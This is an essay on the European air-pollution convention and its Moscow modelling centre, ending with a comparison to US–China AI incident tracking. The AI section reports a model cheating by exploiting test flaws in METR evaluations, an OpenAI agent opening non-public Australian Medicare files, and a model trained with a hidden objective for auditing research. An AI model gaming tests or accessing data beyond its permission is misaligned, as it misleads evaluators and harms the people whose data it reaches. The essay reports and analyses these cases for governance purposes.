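| Belarus | 1980 | 1985 | sulphur 1985, nitrogen oxides |
| Ukraine | 1980 | 1985 | sulphur 1985, nitrogen oxides |
| Moldova | 1995 | 2016 | both Aarhus protocols |
| Armenia | 1997 | 2014 | none |
| Georgia | 1999 | 2013 | none |
| Kyrgyzstan | 2000 | no | none |
| Kazakhstan | 2001 | no | none |
| Azerbaijan | 2002 | no | none |

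Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan had accepted only the convention itself, which required them to "endeavour" to reduce pollution. They had no emission targets and did not have to help fund the monitoring network. Georgia and Moldova joined the financing protocol within a few years of signing association agreements with the European Union. The prospect of closer ties may have helped, as it had in Bulgaria, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Armenia joined in the same period while preparing to enter a Russian-led economic union.

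Measurements in the region were sparse. Armenia ran one EMEP station, at Amberd, and Georgia one, at Abastumani, both in the mountains.

Reporting had meanwhile become more demanding. The standard map now has cells a tenth of a degree wide. At the latitude of Minsk, about 300 of them fit into one of the 150-kilometre squares the Soviet Union had refused to give figures for. To fill in such a map, officials need the position and fuel use of every large plant, and must use road and population data to spread emissions from traffic and domestic heating over the cells. In December 2022 the parties considered guidelines that dropped the option of using the older 50-kilometre squares. According to the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* (2023), the EU's delegates supported the change but hoped it would not "create a new barrier" for Eastern Europe,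 the Caucasus, Central Asia and the western Balkans. By then, a shortage of staff and data was probably a bigger obstacle for the smaller states than secrecy.

The Executive Body had set up a coordinating group in 2010 to help the region, led by Russia. The Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland paid for extra secretariat staff, consultants and travel. EFCA, a federation of European clean-air associations, called Russia's leadership "not a happy choice" because its compliance record was no better than the other members'. EFCA wrote this after the invasion, when the criticism was easy to make. Still, Russia had ratified so few protocols itself that it was poorly placed to persuade its neighbours to join the newer ones.

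### The easier terms of 2012

In May 2012 the parties revised the Gothenburg protocol, partly to bring these countries in. The new text set percentage cuts in emissions for 2020, measured from 2005 levels, and covered fine particles for the first time. A state that joined between 2013 and 2019 could phase in the emission limits for plants, fuels and vehicles on its own timetable, and could put off the last of them until 2030.

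The revised text took effect only on 7 October 2019, according to UNECE's *Report on the review of the Protocol to Abate Acidification, Eutrophication* (2022). That was twelve weeks before the period for joining on easier terms ended. Before the text took effect, governments could ratify it but could not rely on it. Western countries were largely responsible for the delay, because two thirds of the protocol's existing parties had to accept the changes first, and most of those were EU members. Austria did not accept them until June 2024, according to the United Nations' *Modification du texte et des annexes II à IX du Protocole* (2024).

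The 2005 base year was also awkward for countries whose industry had collapsed in the 1990s. Suppose one of them emitted 250,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1990, 100,000 in 2005 and 130,000 in 2012, as factories reopened. To cut emissions 20 per cent from the 2005 level, it would have to reach 80,000 tonnes, 38 per cent below its 2012 emissions, and it would get no credit for the large fall before 2005. Britain had made the same complaint about the 1980 base year.

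But governments proposed their own percentages, so an Eastern state could have asked for a small one. The limits for individual plants were probably harder to accept, because they would eventually apply to old boilers whose owners had little money to replace them. None of the nine states had joined the Gothenburg protocol by December 2022, when the parties finished reviewing it.

### From Moscow to Ljubljana

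In 2022 Ukraine's Ministry of Environmental Protection and Natural Resources (2022) told a convention meeting that the fighting had released about as much pollution as a large metallurgical works releases in a year, and that some of it was drifting into other countries. The estimate was preliminary, and outsiders could hardly check it while the fighting continued. Despite the war, the ministry had prepared its annual emissions report.

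At the Executive Body's session that December, Ukraine objected to including the Moscow centre in the budget for 2023. The EU's delegates, who had condemned the invasion and Belarus's part in it at the start of the meeting, agreed that the parties should reconsider where the centre was based. They proposed that EMEP's Steering Body examine the options within a year. They also wanted to keep some geographical balance among the centres and invited offers from Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia.

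Russia also gave up the chair of the coordinating group at that session, and Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova left the group, according to the Ukrainian ministry's account in EcoPolitic's *Ukraine managed to eliminate the international climate group*. The headline's claim that the group was eliminated goes too far, since UNECE's *Annotated provisional agenda for the forty-third session* (2023) mentions only a review of the group's mandate, scope and composition.

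The Steering Body took up the Moscow centre's future in September 2023, as UNECE's *Ordre du jour provisoire annoté de la neuvième session commune* (2023) shows. In December the Executive Body chose the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana, Slovenia, as the new host from 1 January 2024 (Decision 2023/1, listed in UNECE's *Recent developments under the Convention*, 2024). The Moscow centre remained part of EMEP until the end of 2023, almost two years after the invasion.

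The EU's stated reason was "the current circumstances", meaning the war. Its statements at the two sessions contain no complaint about the quality of the Moscow centre's work.

Slovenia had a suitable institute but is an EU member far from Central Asia. Georgia and Ukraine had both offered to host a centre, and the EU did not want to turn them down. According to the Council of the European Union's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2024), the EU supported planning another centre to help experts in the region work with the existing ones.

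### Metals, mercury and old pollution

The Moscow institute had earlier calculated how sulphur crossed the Soviet border, but by the time it closed as an EMEP centre it specialised in heavy metals and persistent organic pollutants, the subjects of the two Aarhus protocols. The institute developed a model for these substances, GLEMOS. According to its successor organisation in Russia, ANO ESC "EAST", the model tracks how they move through the air and build up elsewhere in the environment.

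The old sulphur model stopped following a pollutant once it reached the ground. That does not work for mercury or for many organic pollutants, because they can evaporate again years later. In its simplest form, the amount $S$ stored in a region's soil changes like this:

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = D - (e + r)\,S$$

$D$ is the deposition each year, $e$ the fraction of the stock that evaporates each year, and $r$ the fraction that breaks down or washes away. If 10 kilograms fall each year, 2 per cent of the stock evaporates and 8 per cent breaks down or washes away, the soil eventually holds 100 kilograms and releases 2 kilograms a year. If deposition then stops, seven years later the soil still holds about half its stock and releases about 1 kilogram a year. A source–receptor matrix for such a pollutant must therefore include an entry for emissions from earlier decades as well as for today's emitters,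 and governments cannot reduce that entry by closing factories now.

Some of the expertise moved to Ljubljana with Oleg Travnikov, a former modeller at the Moscow centre who now leads the work there. Travnikov, Gačnik and colleagues (2024), in *EMEP MSC-E activities*, describe a year spent partly on installing the model on new computers, revising its mercury chemistry and preparing for routine calculations. The Jožef Stefan Institute was still recruiting for the Ljubljana centre that year, as its *Emploment Opportunity for a Postdoctoral Research Associate at MSC-E* shows.

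In October 2025 the new team published EMEP's status report on these pollutants, *Transboundary pollution by heavy metals and POPs* (Travnikov, Garcia Arevalo and colleagues, 2025). *EMEP MSC-East activities* (Travnikov, Garcia Arevalo and colleagues, 2026), prepared for a 2026 meeting in Bled, lists work on mercury, dioxins from wildfires, and the sources of soot-related organic pollutants in the Arctic. The team was also using moss samples to test the model.

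The calculations survived the move, after a year of rebuilding. The convention has had less success in replacing a centre that could work in Russian with experts in the former Soviet republics. The EU's support for a further centre in the region suggests that Ljubljana alone would not fill that role. The parties also lost a group of scientists inside Russia whose job was to work with them. ANO ESC "EAST" no longer works for EMEP, but it says it is continuing the Moscow centre's research and offers a public version of GLEMOS for lead, cadmium, mercury and benzo[a]pyrene, a product of incomplete burning.

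### Russia stops paying

On 14 June 2024 Russia announced that it was leaving the protocol on EMEP's financing. TASS's *Russia withdrawing from Protocol to Transboundary Air Pollution Convention* described this as a response to the centre's move, and said that Ukraine had initiated the move and all the European delegations had supported it. Russia would no longer owe money to EMEP but would remain a party to the convention. The United Nations received Russia's notice on 23 July, and the withdrawal took effect on 21 October.

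EMEP could manage without Russia's contribution, which in 2004 had been less than 3 per cent of the budget. While the centre was in Moscow, Russia had probably received more from the budget than it paid in. If it had stayed in the protocol, it would have been helping to pay for the replacement centre in Slovenia.

The centre's move may not be the only reason. In January 2024 the Russian government ordered that its 2023 contribution to UNECE not be paid (Interfax, *Russia not to pay 2023 contribution to UN Economic Commission for Europe*, 2024), and a year later it did the same for 2024 (Interfax, *Russia decides not to pay 2024 contribution to UN Economic Commission*, 2025). UNECE's core budget comes from the United Nations, so these orders presumably concerned money that Russia gave separately. It is unclear whether they covered its contribution to EMEP. Russia was also leaving environmental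 agreements unrelated to the Moscow centre. In August 2025 it gave notice that it was leaving the wetlands convention (Convention on Wetlands, *Denunciation of the Convention by the Russian Federation*, 2025). Vladimir Putin also signed a law ending a 2003 agreement on nuclear clean-up in north-western Russia, although work under it had stopped years earlier (TASS, *Russia withdraws from agreement on multilateral nuclear environmental program*).

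No government has publicly announced that it is leaving the air convention itself, which has 51 parties according to UN Today. Belarus remains in the financing protocol, which Russia has left.

Attendance at meetings is weak evidence of how much cooperation remains. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine all sent representatives to the April 2023 session of UNECE's governing commission (UNECE 2023), and Russia and Ukraine did so again in 2025 (UNECE 2025). But that commission also deals with trade, transport and housing, so a diplomat's presence there is little evidence of what Russian monitoring stations are doing. Of the nine former Soviet republics in the table, only Moldova took part in an online task force meeting on international cooperation in November 2025, according to the Forum for International Cooperation on Air Pollution's *Report of the 3rd Taskforce Meeting*. Norway, France and Poland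 were also absent, so Russia's absence was not necessarily a boycott.

### Why the Moscow centre survived the early 1980s

The centres in Oslo and Moscow kept exchanging results after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979 and while both alliances were deploying new missiles in Europe. The invasion of Ukraine had a different effect partly because Ukraine is a party to the convention. Afghanistan did not belong to UNECE and had no say in EMEP's budget. Ukraine had held its own seat since 1979, though its delegates followed Soviet policy until 1991, and in 2022 it used that seat to object to a specific line in the budget.

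Funding for the Moscow centre had also changed. In the early 1980s it was funded separately, so Western governments that disapproved of Soviet conduct were not supporting a Soviet institute through their EMEP contributions. From 1988 the centres relied on a common budget with compulsory contributions, so Ukraine was helping to pay for the Moscow centre when Russia invaded in 2022.

Above all, by 2022 other scientists could do the centre's work. In 1980 only Moscow had the map of Soviet emissions, so closing the centre would have left a very large gap in EMEP's results. In 2023 Slovenia had the model, computers and skilled staff that the other parties needed.

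The East was no longer one bloc. Poland, the Czech Republic and the other former Soviet allies that had once been among Europe's worst polluters were now EU members and reported to the same EMEP centres as everyone else. In 2024 Poland took over from France as a leader of EMEP's task force on measurements and modelling. EMEP could therefore lose its Moscow centre and still receive reports from the countries that Western scientists had known least about in the 1970s.

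One can still argue that the parties gave up a link that had proved its worth when relations were at their worst. Soviet and Western governments had valued the convention partly because they had so few other safe subjects to discuss. Keeping the centre might have preserved some contact between scientists, and the parties could have taken a smaller step, such as suspending its funding. But Russia refused to pay UNECE and left the wetlands convention, so it is doubtful that a centre in Moscow would have kept official cooperation going for long. The parties did not try to expel Russia, and it can return to EMEP's budget by rejoining the protocol.

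### Revising the Gothenburg protocol with little money

The December 2023 session that moved the centre also began another revision of the Gothenburg protocol. One aim is again to make it easier for countries in Eastern Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia to join. A year later, the working group in charge was discussing five approaches. The Council of the European Union's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution (CLRTAP)* (2025) describes all five as more tailored than the present uniform rules, and says the EU is prepared to consider any of them if the protocol remains ambitious. It also raises the possibility of a newcomer reporting a national programme for reducing pollution instead of accepting a percentage cut. That would remove the problem of the base year, but it would leave other governments with much less to check, because a country can publish a programme every few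 years while its emissions rise.

Under the draft timetable of 2023, the revision was due to be finished by December 2025, a deadline the EU thought very tight. When the Executive Body met in Geneva from 8 to 11 December 2025, the parties were still discussing the main elements. AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision* reports that they agreed on frameworks for halving the damage to health and ecosystems by 2040. They also repeated that methane matters because it helps form ozone, according to Pollution Online's *To Further Tackle Air Pollution, Progress Continues On Gothenburg Protocol Revision* (2025). The EU had earlier favoured a health target for the whole region that would not bind individual countries.

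How demanding "halving" is depends on whether modellers account for population change. In a static calculation, they keep the number and ages of people fixed, so deaths fall only because the air gets cleaner. In a dynamic one, they include expected changes, such as ageing, which makes more people vulnerable to dying from air pollution. Suppose that ageing alone would raise these deaths from 100 to 125. Halving the risk would meet a static target but leave 62.5 deaths. Governments would have to cut the risk by 60 per cent to reduce deaths to 50. AirClim, a Swedish environmental group, warns that the static assumption could weaken the protocol's ambition, particularly for the EU.

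The convention is short of money for reasons that have little to do with Russia. In 2022 the secretariat sent its requests for contributions late, which the EU said had done "significant harm" to all the centres. The EU then agreed to cut back the convention's work temporarily in 2023. By December 2024 it was linking the secretariat's difficulties to the wider financial crisis at the United Nations. The parties still lacked the resources for all the work the revision required, and the EU agreed that the remaining funds should go to the centres for emission inventories and for cost modelling. It also accepted a proposed minimum of $1,000 per contribution, because very small transfers cost too much to handle, but it wanted to hear from the governments that would have to pay more.

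## 2023–2026: joint tracking of AI risks compared with joint tracking of air pollution

On 25 September 2026, almost three years after EMEP's Moscow centre lost its role, the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about artificial intelligence (AI) incidents and agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks. The two countries lead the field and distrust each other, so they face some of the problems that the Soviet Union and the West faced when they set up EMEP.

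People who look for precedents for AI agreements often turn to arms control. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) examines five arrangements, covering nuclear safeguards, strategic nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, biological weapons and arms exports, and concludes that any AI agreement would probably need effective verification. It cites as a warning the Biological Weapons Convention, which relied on governments' own reports and failed to detect a secret Soviet weapons programme.

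The air convention also relied on governments' own reports and had no inspectors, yet governments accepted many of its results. Because it is not among the five cases, comparing it with AI is an inference from the convention's history, not a finding from research on AI governance. The comparison also has to account for the fact that sulphur was never a weapon.

### What governments have set up since 2023

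The *International AI Safety Report* originated at a November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, that both the United States and China attended. An international expert group chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio reviews published research on what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The group does not test AI systems itself, so it can report a disagreement between two laboratories but cannot settle it.

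The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and are supposed to summarise the evidence every year. When the Assembly approved the members in February 2026, the United States voted against them.

Several governments have institutes that test AI models. A network of these institutes, founded in November 2024, had held three joint testing exercises by July 2025. The OECD, which ran the sulphur study of the 1970s, now collects reports of AI incidents. It defines an "incident" as an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and a "hazard" as one in which it plausibly could. In 2025 it added a common 29-item reporting form. The form is voluntary, and the OECD's public database relies on news coverage.

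| Arrangement | What it produces | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | reviews of research | did not back the 2026 edition | takes part |
| UN scientific panel | yearly summaries of evidence | voted against its membership | voted for it |
| Network of national institutes | joint tests of models | member | not a member |
| OECD incident work | definitions, a database and a reporting form | member | not a member |
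| US–China channel and dialogue | warnings and talks | takes part | takes part |

The efforts in the third and fourth rows resemble the OECD study of sulphur, which had good instruments but no Eastern members. The US–China arrangement includes the two countries that matter most but so far has no instruments.

### The exchange due in November

Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. The two sides kept American export controls on computer chips out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two countries had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026).

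The presidents, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, then approved the channel and the dialogue in Washington. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* finds the two governments' statements similar, except that the American one replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence". The next exchange was due in November. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the article, asked whether the agreement defined an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

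The Chinese state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天 set out a fuller agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It reported that the specific questions had been left for November because time was short in September. It wanted the two sides to agree on grades of risk, on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and on what should happen if one side failed to report. It argued that nobody can build up a record of cases without notification, or learn how the risks develop without that record. EMEP's founders could have made almost the same argument for their monitoring stations.

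On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Nine days later the presidents met again at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

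Back in Washington, Trump announced the two countries would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

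It is unclear whether the dialogue itself met in November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th. Three days before that date, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting only as planned for November. In December the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on the South China Morning Post. The article adds that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting in Shenzhen. That does not rule out an unpublicized session on the 27th, and both governments could cite the presidents' own conversation as the promised exchange.

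### An agreed quantity

EMEP's laboratories all knew what they were trying to measure, even when they disagreed about how much sulphur was on a filter, whereas laboratories that test AI often have not agreed on what to measure.

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, a model from the American company OpenAI, on a test in which the model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Each score depends partly on the harness, the software that passes the model the task, stores what it has done so far and carries out its moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used features OpenAI had designed for managing the model's memory. Both scores are correct, but the lower one is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while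 the higher one is closer to what a well-equipped user could get out of this model.

The second example comes from METR, an American research organisation that estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Its main measure is the "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026 METR's estimates for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting a flaw in the test to pass.

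The range is so wide because of how the measure works. METR fits a curve to a model's results on tasks of different lengths. In a simplified form,

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ describes how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is one half.

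Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It completes 8 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 2. With $\beta$ set to 1, counting cheating as failure gives a success rate of 40 per cent and a time horizon of 10.7 hours, while counting it as success gives 90 per cent and 144 hours for the same attempts.

METR's higher time-horizon figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is at least 24 times the lower one, or more than four and a half doublings. If time horizons doubled every four months, that would be about a year and a half of progress. Two governments could disagree by that much about how far ahead a rival was, even with the same test results.

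### What an intercomparison would settle

In an intercomparison, several institutes would test the same model on the same tasks without seeing one another's results. Differences between their scores would then come from their testing methods or from chance, which they could estimate by repeating the runs. The institutes would learn how far to trust each other's figures. A government would also find out whether a rival's institute was competent before it had to rely on that institute's results.

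EMEP's modellers could also correct the results of a laboratory that always measured too little by multiplying them by a fixed factor. A fixed factor would not correct for differences between harnesses. GPT-6 Astra's score rose by a factor of 1.59 with OpenAI's features, but applying that factor to a model that scored 70 per cent with the standard harness would give an impossible score of more than 110 per cent.

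An intercomparison also cannot show which harness is right, because no one can prepare a model with a known general capability the way a chemist can prepare a test sample with a known amount of sulphur. Whether cheating counts as success is also a matter of definition. Someone worried about how much useful work a model can do should count it as failure, while someone worried about models that evade controls should record it as a separate result. Governments would have to choose a convention, as EMEP's members did when they decided to take one sample a day, and could then use an intercomparison to check whether everyone was following it.

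For narrower questions, testers can prepare something like a known sample. In 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had much less access to the model and its training data, did not. Institutes in rival countries could exchange such models to learn how often each institute would miss a concealed flaw. The models could be small and old, so neither side would have to give up anything valuable.

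The existing network's joint exercises come closest to this. The first, in 2024, used a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. The third, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, for problems such as leaking sensitive information. Chinese institutes could run the same tests on the same kind of model without joining the network. So far, the two governments have mentioned only exchanging practices, which would be like laboratories comparing their manuals.

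The two sides also need common definitions to count incidents, even though incidents look easier to count than capabilities. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said at a forum in Hong Kong that the two countries should agree on what an AI accident is and which incidents they must report, according to The Free Press Journal. Even with a common definition, the totals could mislead, because for the first few years they would mainly reflect how well each country reported. If each country had 100 serious incidents a year, but one reported 90 and the other 20, the more honest country would appear four and a half times as dangerous.

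This first feature of the air system therefore applies only partly to AI. Governments could agree on a set of tests, the rules for running them and a few classes of incident, but they have no equivalent of the tonne of sulphur, which meant the same in 2000 as in 1980. Once a model scores 99.9 per cent on an AI test, the test cannot measure further improvement, so the institutes would have to replace tests often and run the old and new ones side by side to keep results comparable over time.

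### The Australian Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach, which may have caused harm, crossed a national border. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened.

The next table adds a hypothetical rule requiring a company to send a first warning within three days of discovering a serious incident. Some entries are ranges because the exact day in August is not given here.

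| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the files | 18 June | 0 |
| OpenAI learns of it | August | 44–74 |
| Warning due under a three-day rule | 4 August – 3 September | 47–77 |
| OpenAI tells the Australian government | 10 September | 84 |

The rule would have brought the warning one to five weeks earlier, but it would not have shortened the first six weeks or more, when OpenAI itself did not know. To shorten that period, the system would also have to require companies to check regularly what their agents have been doing.

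A shared record would have had its first entry in August at the earliest. The entry would have given the date of the event (18 June), the date of its discovery, the country and type of system affected, the model involved, whether the agent was still active, and a provisional grade of severity. Later entries would have added which files the agent opened and what OpenAI did to prevent a repetition. Keeping the date of the event separate from the date of the report would prevent a batch of late reports from being mistaken for a rise in incidents. EMEP's tables needed the same separation because results appeared long after the samples were taken.

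None of the existing arrangements would have produced this record. The OECD's database could not have included the case before it became news. The US–China channel did not exist yet, and Australia is not part of it. California requires AI developers to report some critical incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them, but its definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so opening the Medicare files may well have fallen outside it. Even if the rule had applied, the report would have gone to California, and the deadline would have fallen between 16 August and 15 September, so OpenAI's notice of 10 September might have been within the limit.

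### Tracing harm to its source

EMEP's source–receptor matrix worked because geography and weather largely determined where each country's sulphur fell. They do not determine an AI agent's path between computers, and next year's incidents may come from different places than this year's, so a similar table of averages for AI would be of little use.

In individual cases, though, investigators may be able to trace an AI incident more precisely than anyone could trace acid rain. A server can log each request it receives, and an AI company can log each step its agent takes. If the two logs match in time and content, investigators can identify a single source. Such a case is closer to the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which everyone knew where the fumes came from, than to the acidification of Norway's lakes.

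The match requires the company's cooperation, because the server's record alone may show only that the request came from a rented computer. It is much harder if anyone can download and run the model, since the developer has no record of what other people's copies do. Some of the harms people fear from AI, such as fake videos eroding trust, build up from many sources. Tracking those harms would involve working out how much each source contributed, as the air convention did for pollution, but without chemistry to help.

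Intent is another problem that sulphur did not pose. No one suspected Britain of deliberately polluting Norway with its power stations, but a government that finds a foreign AI agent in its power grid may suspect an attack. The Straits Times quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

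For that purpose, a warning has to arrive within hours, before anyone retaliates. EMEP's stations reported their data about a year and a half late, which was fast enough for a problem as slow as lake acidification. A better precedent for the warning channel is the agreement on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments concluded in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. EMEP is a precedent for the slower work of keeping and comparing records.

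### Reports that protect secrets

In each security agreement they studied, Wasil and colleagues found that more openness makes verification work better but can expose state or commercial secrets. The United States rejected a proposal for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. In AI, the secrets include training methods and a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which a thief could copy. A detailed account of an incident could also teach others how to cause one.

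The Soviet Union withheld its emission map and reported only the sulphur that crossed its border. An AI company or its government could do something similar by running an agreed test on its own premises and reporting the score, the test harness and the scoring rules, without giving outsiders access to the model. For incidents, it could report the date, type, severity and country affected, but leave out the method. A foreign government can count a case or ask for talks about it without knowing how an AI agent got into a system.

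Both sides seem open to limited reporting of this kind. The Chinese commentary lists what information to share as a matter for negotiation, and Bessent spoke of promptly warning the other side about serious incidents. Neither side has described a format.

The weakness of the Soviet arrangement would carry over too, because outsiders could not tell what a company's report left out. A company could test a weaker version of its model, or leave its most capable one off the list. Outsiders could catch some of this by running the same tests after a model's release, but companies use many models internally for weeks or months first, and some are never released.

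### What never leaves the company

The most serious objection to the comparison is that a company can keep a powerful AI model, or an accident it caught in time, entirely inside its own buildings. Sulphur from a Soviet smelter, by contrast, came down in Finland, where chemists could measure it whether or not Moscow reported it.

EMEP worked politically even though the Soviet Union kept its emission map secret throughout the Cold War. Rival governments still began joint monitoring and agreed on a report that gave each side something useful. It would therefore be a mistake to require full access to AI companies before starting to track AI risks jointly.

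But EMEP could do without the map because it could measure pollution that had crossed the border. A monitoring station could expose a country's false report only if that country supplied a large share of the sulphur arriving at the station. Nothing crosses the border from an AI model that no one outside the company has used, so even a perfect instrument abroad could not detect it.

A company's agents might cause 100 serious incidents in a year. Ninety stay inside its own systems and ten reach other organizations' systems, whose owners notice five. If the company reports only two of the ten, those owners can expose the underreporting. But if it reports all ten and none of the ninety, its reporting will look complete to every outsider. Most early warnings would come from near-misses, which mostly stay inside the company.

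Outsiders also checked Soviet-era emissions against fuel statistics, and AI has a rough equivalent in chips and electricity. A data centre is hard to hide, and its power supply limits how much computing it can do. But computing power is only loosely linked to capability, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same amount, whereas a tonne of a given coal releases about the same amount of sulphur every year. Computing power is also the most politically awkward subject to track jointly. The United States kept chip controls out of the September proposal, and on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, its Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Global Times reports that China objected.

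Soviet officials also knew where their smelters were, whereas governments today may not know what AI companies are doing. The companies may not know either, as OpenAI's delay in the Medicare case illustrates. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion in Hong Kong, cautioned that developers may not be able to tell in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it, according to The Free Press Journal. An honest report to a foreign government can therefore be wrong because the government or the company lacked the facts, a problem that Soviet sulphur totals did not have.

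The Soviet precedent therefore supports joint tracking of AI models already on sale and of incidents that affect another country, but not of activity inside companies. Tracking that activity would first require national laws that make companies report it to their own governments, which could then pass on a summary, as Moscow did with its figures for pollution crossing borders. Gong Ke has urged mandatory incident reporting, but China had no comprehensive AI law by December 2026. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", and neither China nor the United States looks close to a common rule.

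### Centres on both sides and shared funding

EMEP had a modelling centre in each bloc, and each could check the other's results. The US–China dialogue has two senior officials, Bessent and He, and meets within the trade talks. The two governments have announced no joint technical staff. This arrangement gives the dialogue access to powerful people, but a quarrel about tariffs or chips could stop it. The air convention had a permanent host in UNECE, whose secretariat kept working when the governments were barely speaking to each other.

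A joint testing scheme with two centres would be easy to design. An American and a Chinese institute could each run an agreed set of tests on the same downloadable models every few months, exchange the results and publish the differences. Each government would pay for its own institute, as EMEP's members paid for their own stations, and a small common budget could cover shared tasks and translations. EMEP's central budget was $2.14 million in 2004, which suggests that coordination can be cheap. The comparison applies only to these shared costs, because testing the largest AI models costs much more than analysing rainwater.

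American export controls once delayed a computer for EMEP's Moscow centre, and they would cause a similar problem for a Chinese centre testing AI. The centre would need many advanced chips to test large models, and the United States restricts their export to China. The two sides could begin with smaller models, or run the tests more slowly on Chinese-made chips.

The United States and China may not need each other's centres. EMEP, by contrast, could not easily do without its Moscow centre while only Moscow had the Soviet data. An American institute can already download many Chinese models and test them itself, but it has no such access to Chinese companies' unreleased models or to reports of incidents in China. A Chinese centre would be hard to replace only if it contributed information about these.

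Arms control is a less encouraging precedent for when relations break down. Russia stopped inspections under the New START nuclear treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, according to Wasil and colleagues. The Moscow air pollution centre kept its role for longer, and Russia is still a party to the air convention. Modest monitoring seems to last longer than inspections, but it gives less protection.

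### Monitoring before binding limits

Governments began the EMEP monitoring programme in 1977, signed the convention in 1979 and agreed on a numerical limit for sulphur in 1985. This sequence, with monitoring before limits, is the feature that best fits AI politics. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". At the Hong Kong forum, Gao Wen, a member of a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, rejected calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down and said that "development is paramount". Participants still saw room for cooperation on incidents. A government can support joint monitoring without taking a position on whether AI development should slow down.

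The main reason to doubt the comparison is timing. Eight years passed between the start of EMEP and the first limit, and governments had eight more years to meet it. Lakes were dying in the meantime, but the pollutant stayed the same. In eight years, AI systems may have little in common with those the first tests were designed for. A government that dislikes limits can also use monitoring as an excuse to delay them, because it can always ask for better data, as Britain did.

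The legal scholar Gilad Abiri instead suggests in Caixin that the US–China dialogue should next address what developers must do before they release a system. The two governments could discuss this without a common measure of capability, because each could require its own companies to run certain tests and keep certain records, whatever the scores.

The air convention's history gives Abiri's suggestion some support. Governments adopted the 30 per cent limit in 1985, before they had agreed on how to measure the amount of acid each region could bear. An equally crude rule for AI would set a fixed deadline for telling another country that an agent has entered its systems. The two governments would have to define such an incident, but not agree on whether GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7 or 99.9 per cent.
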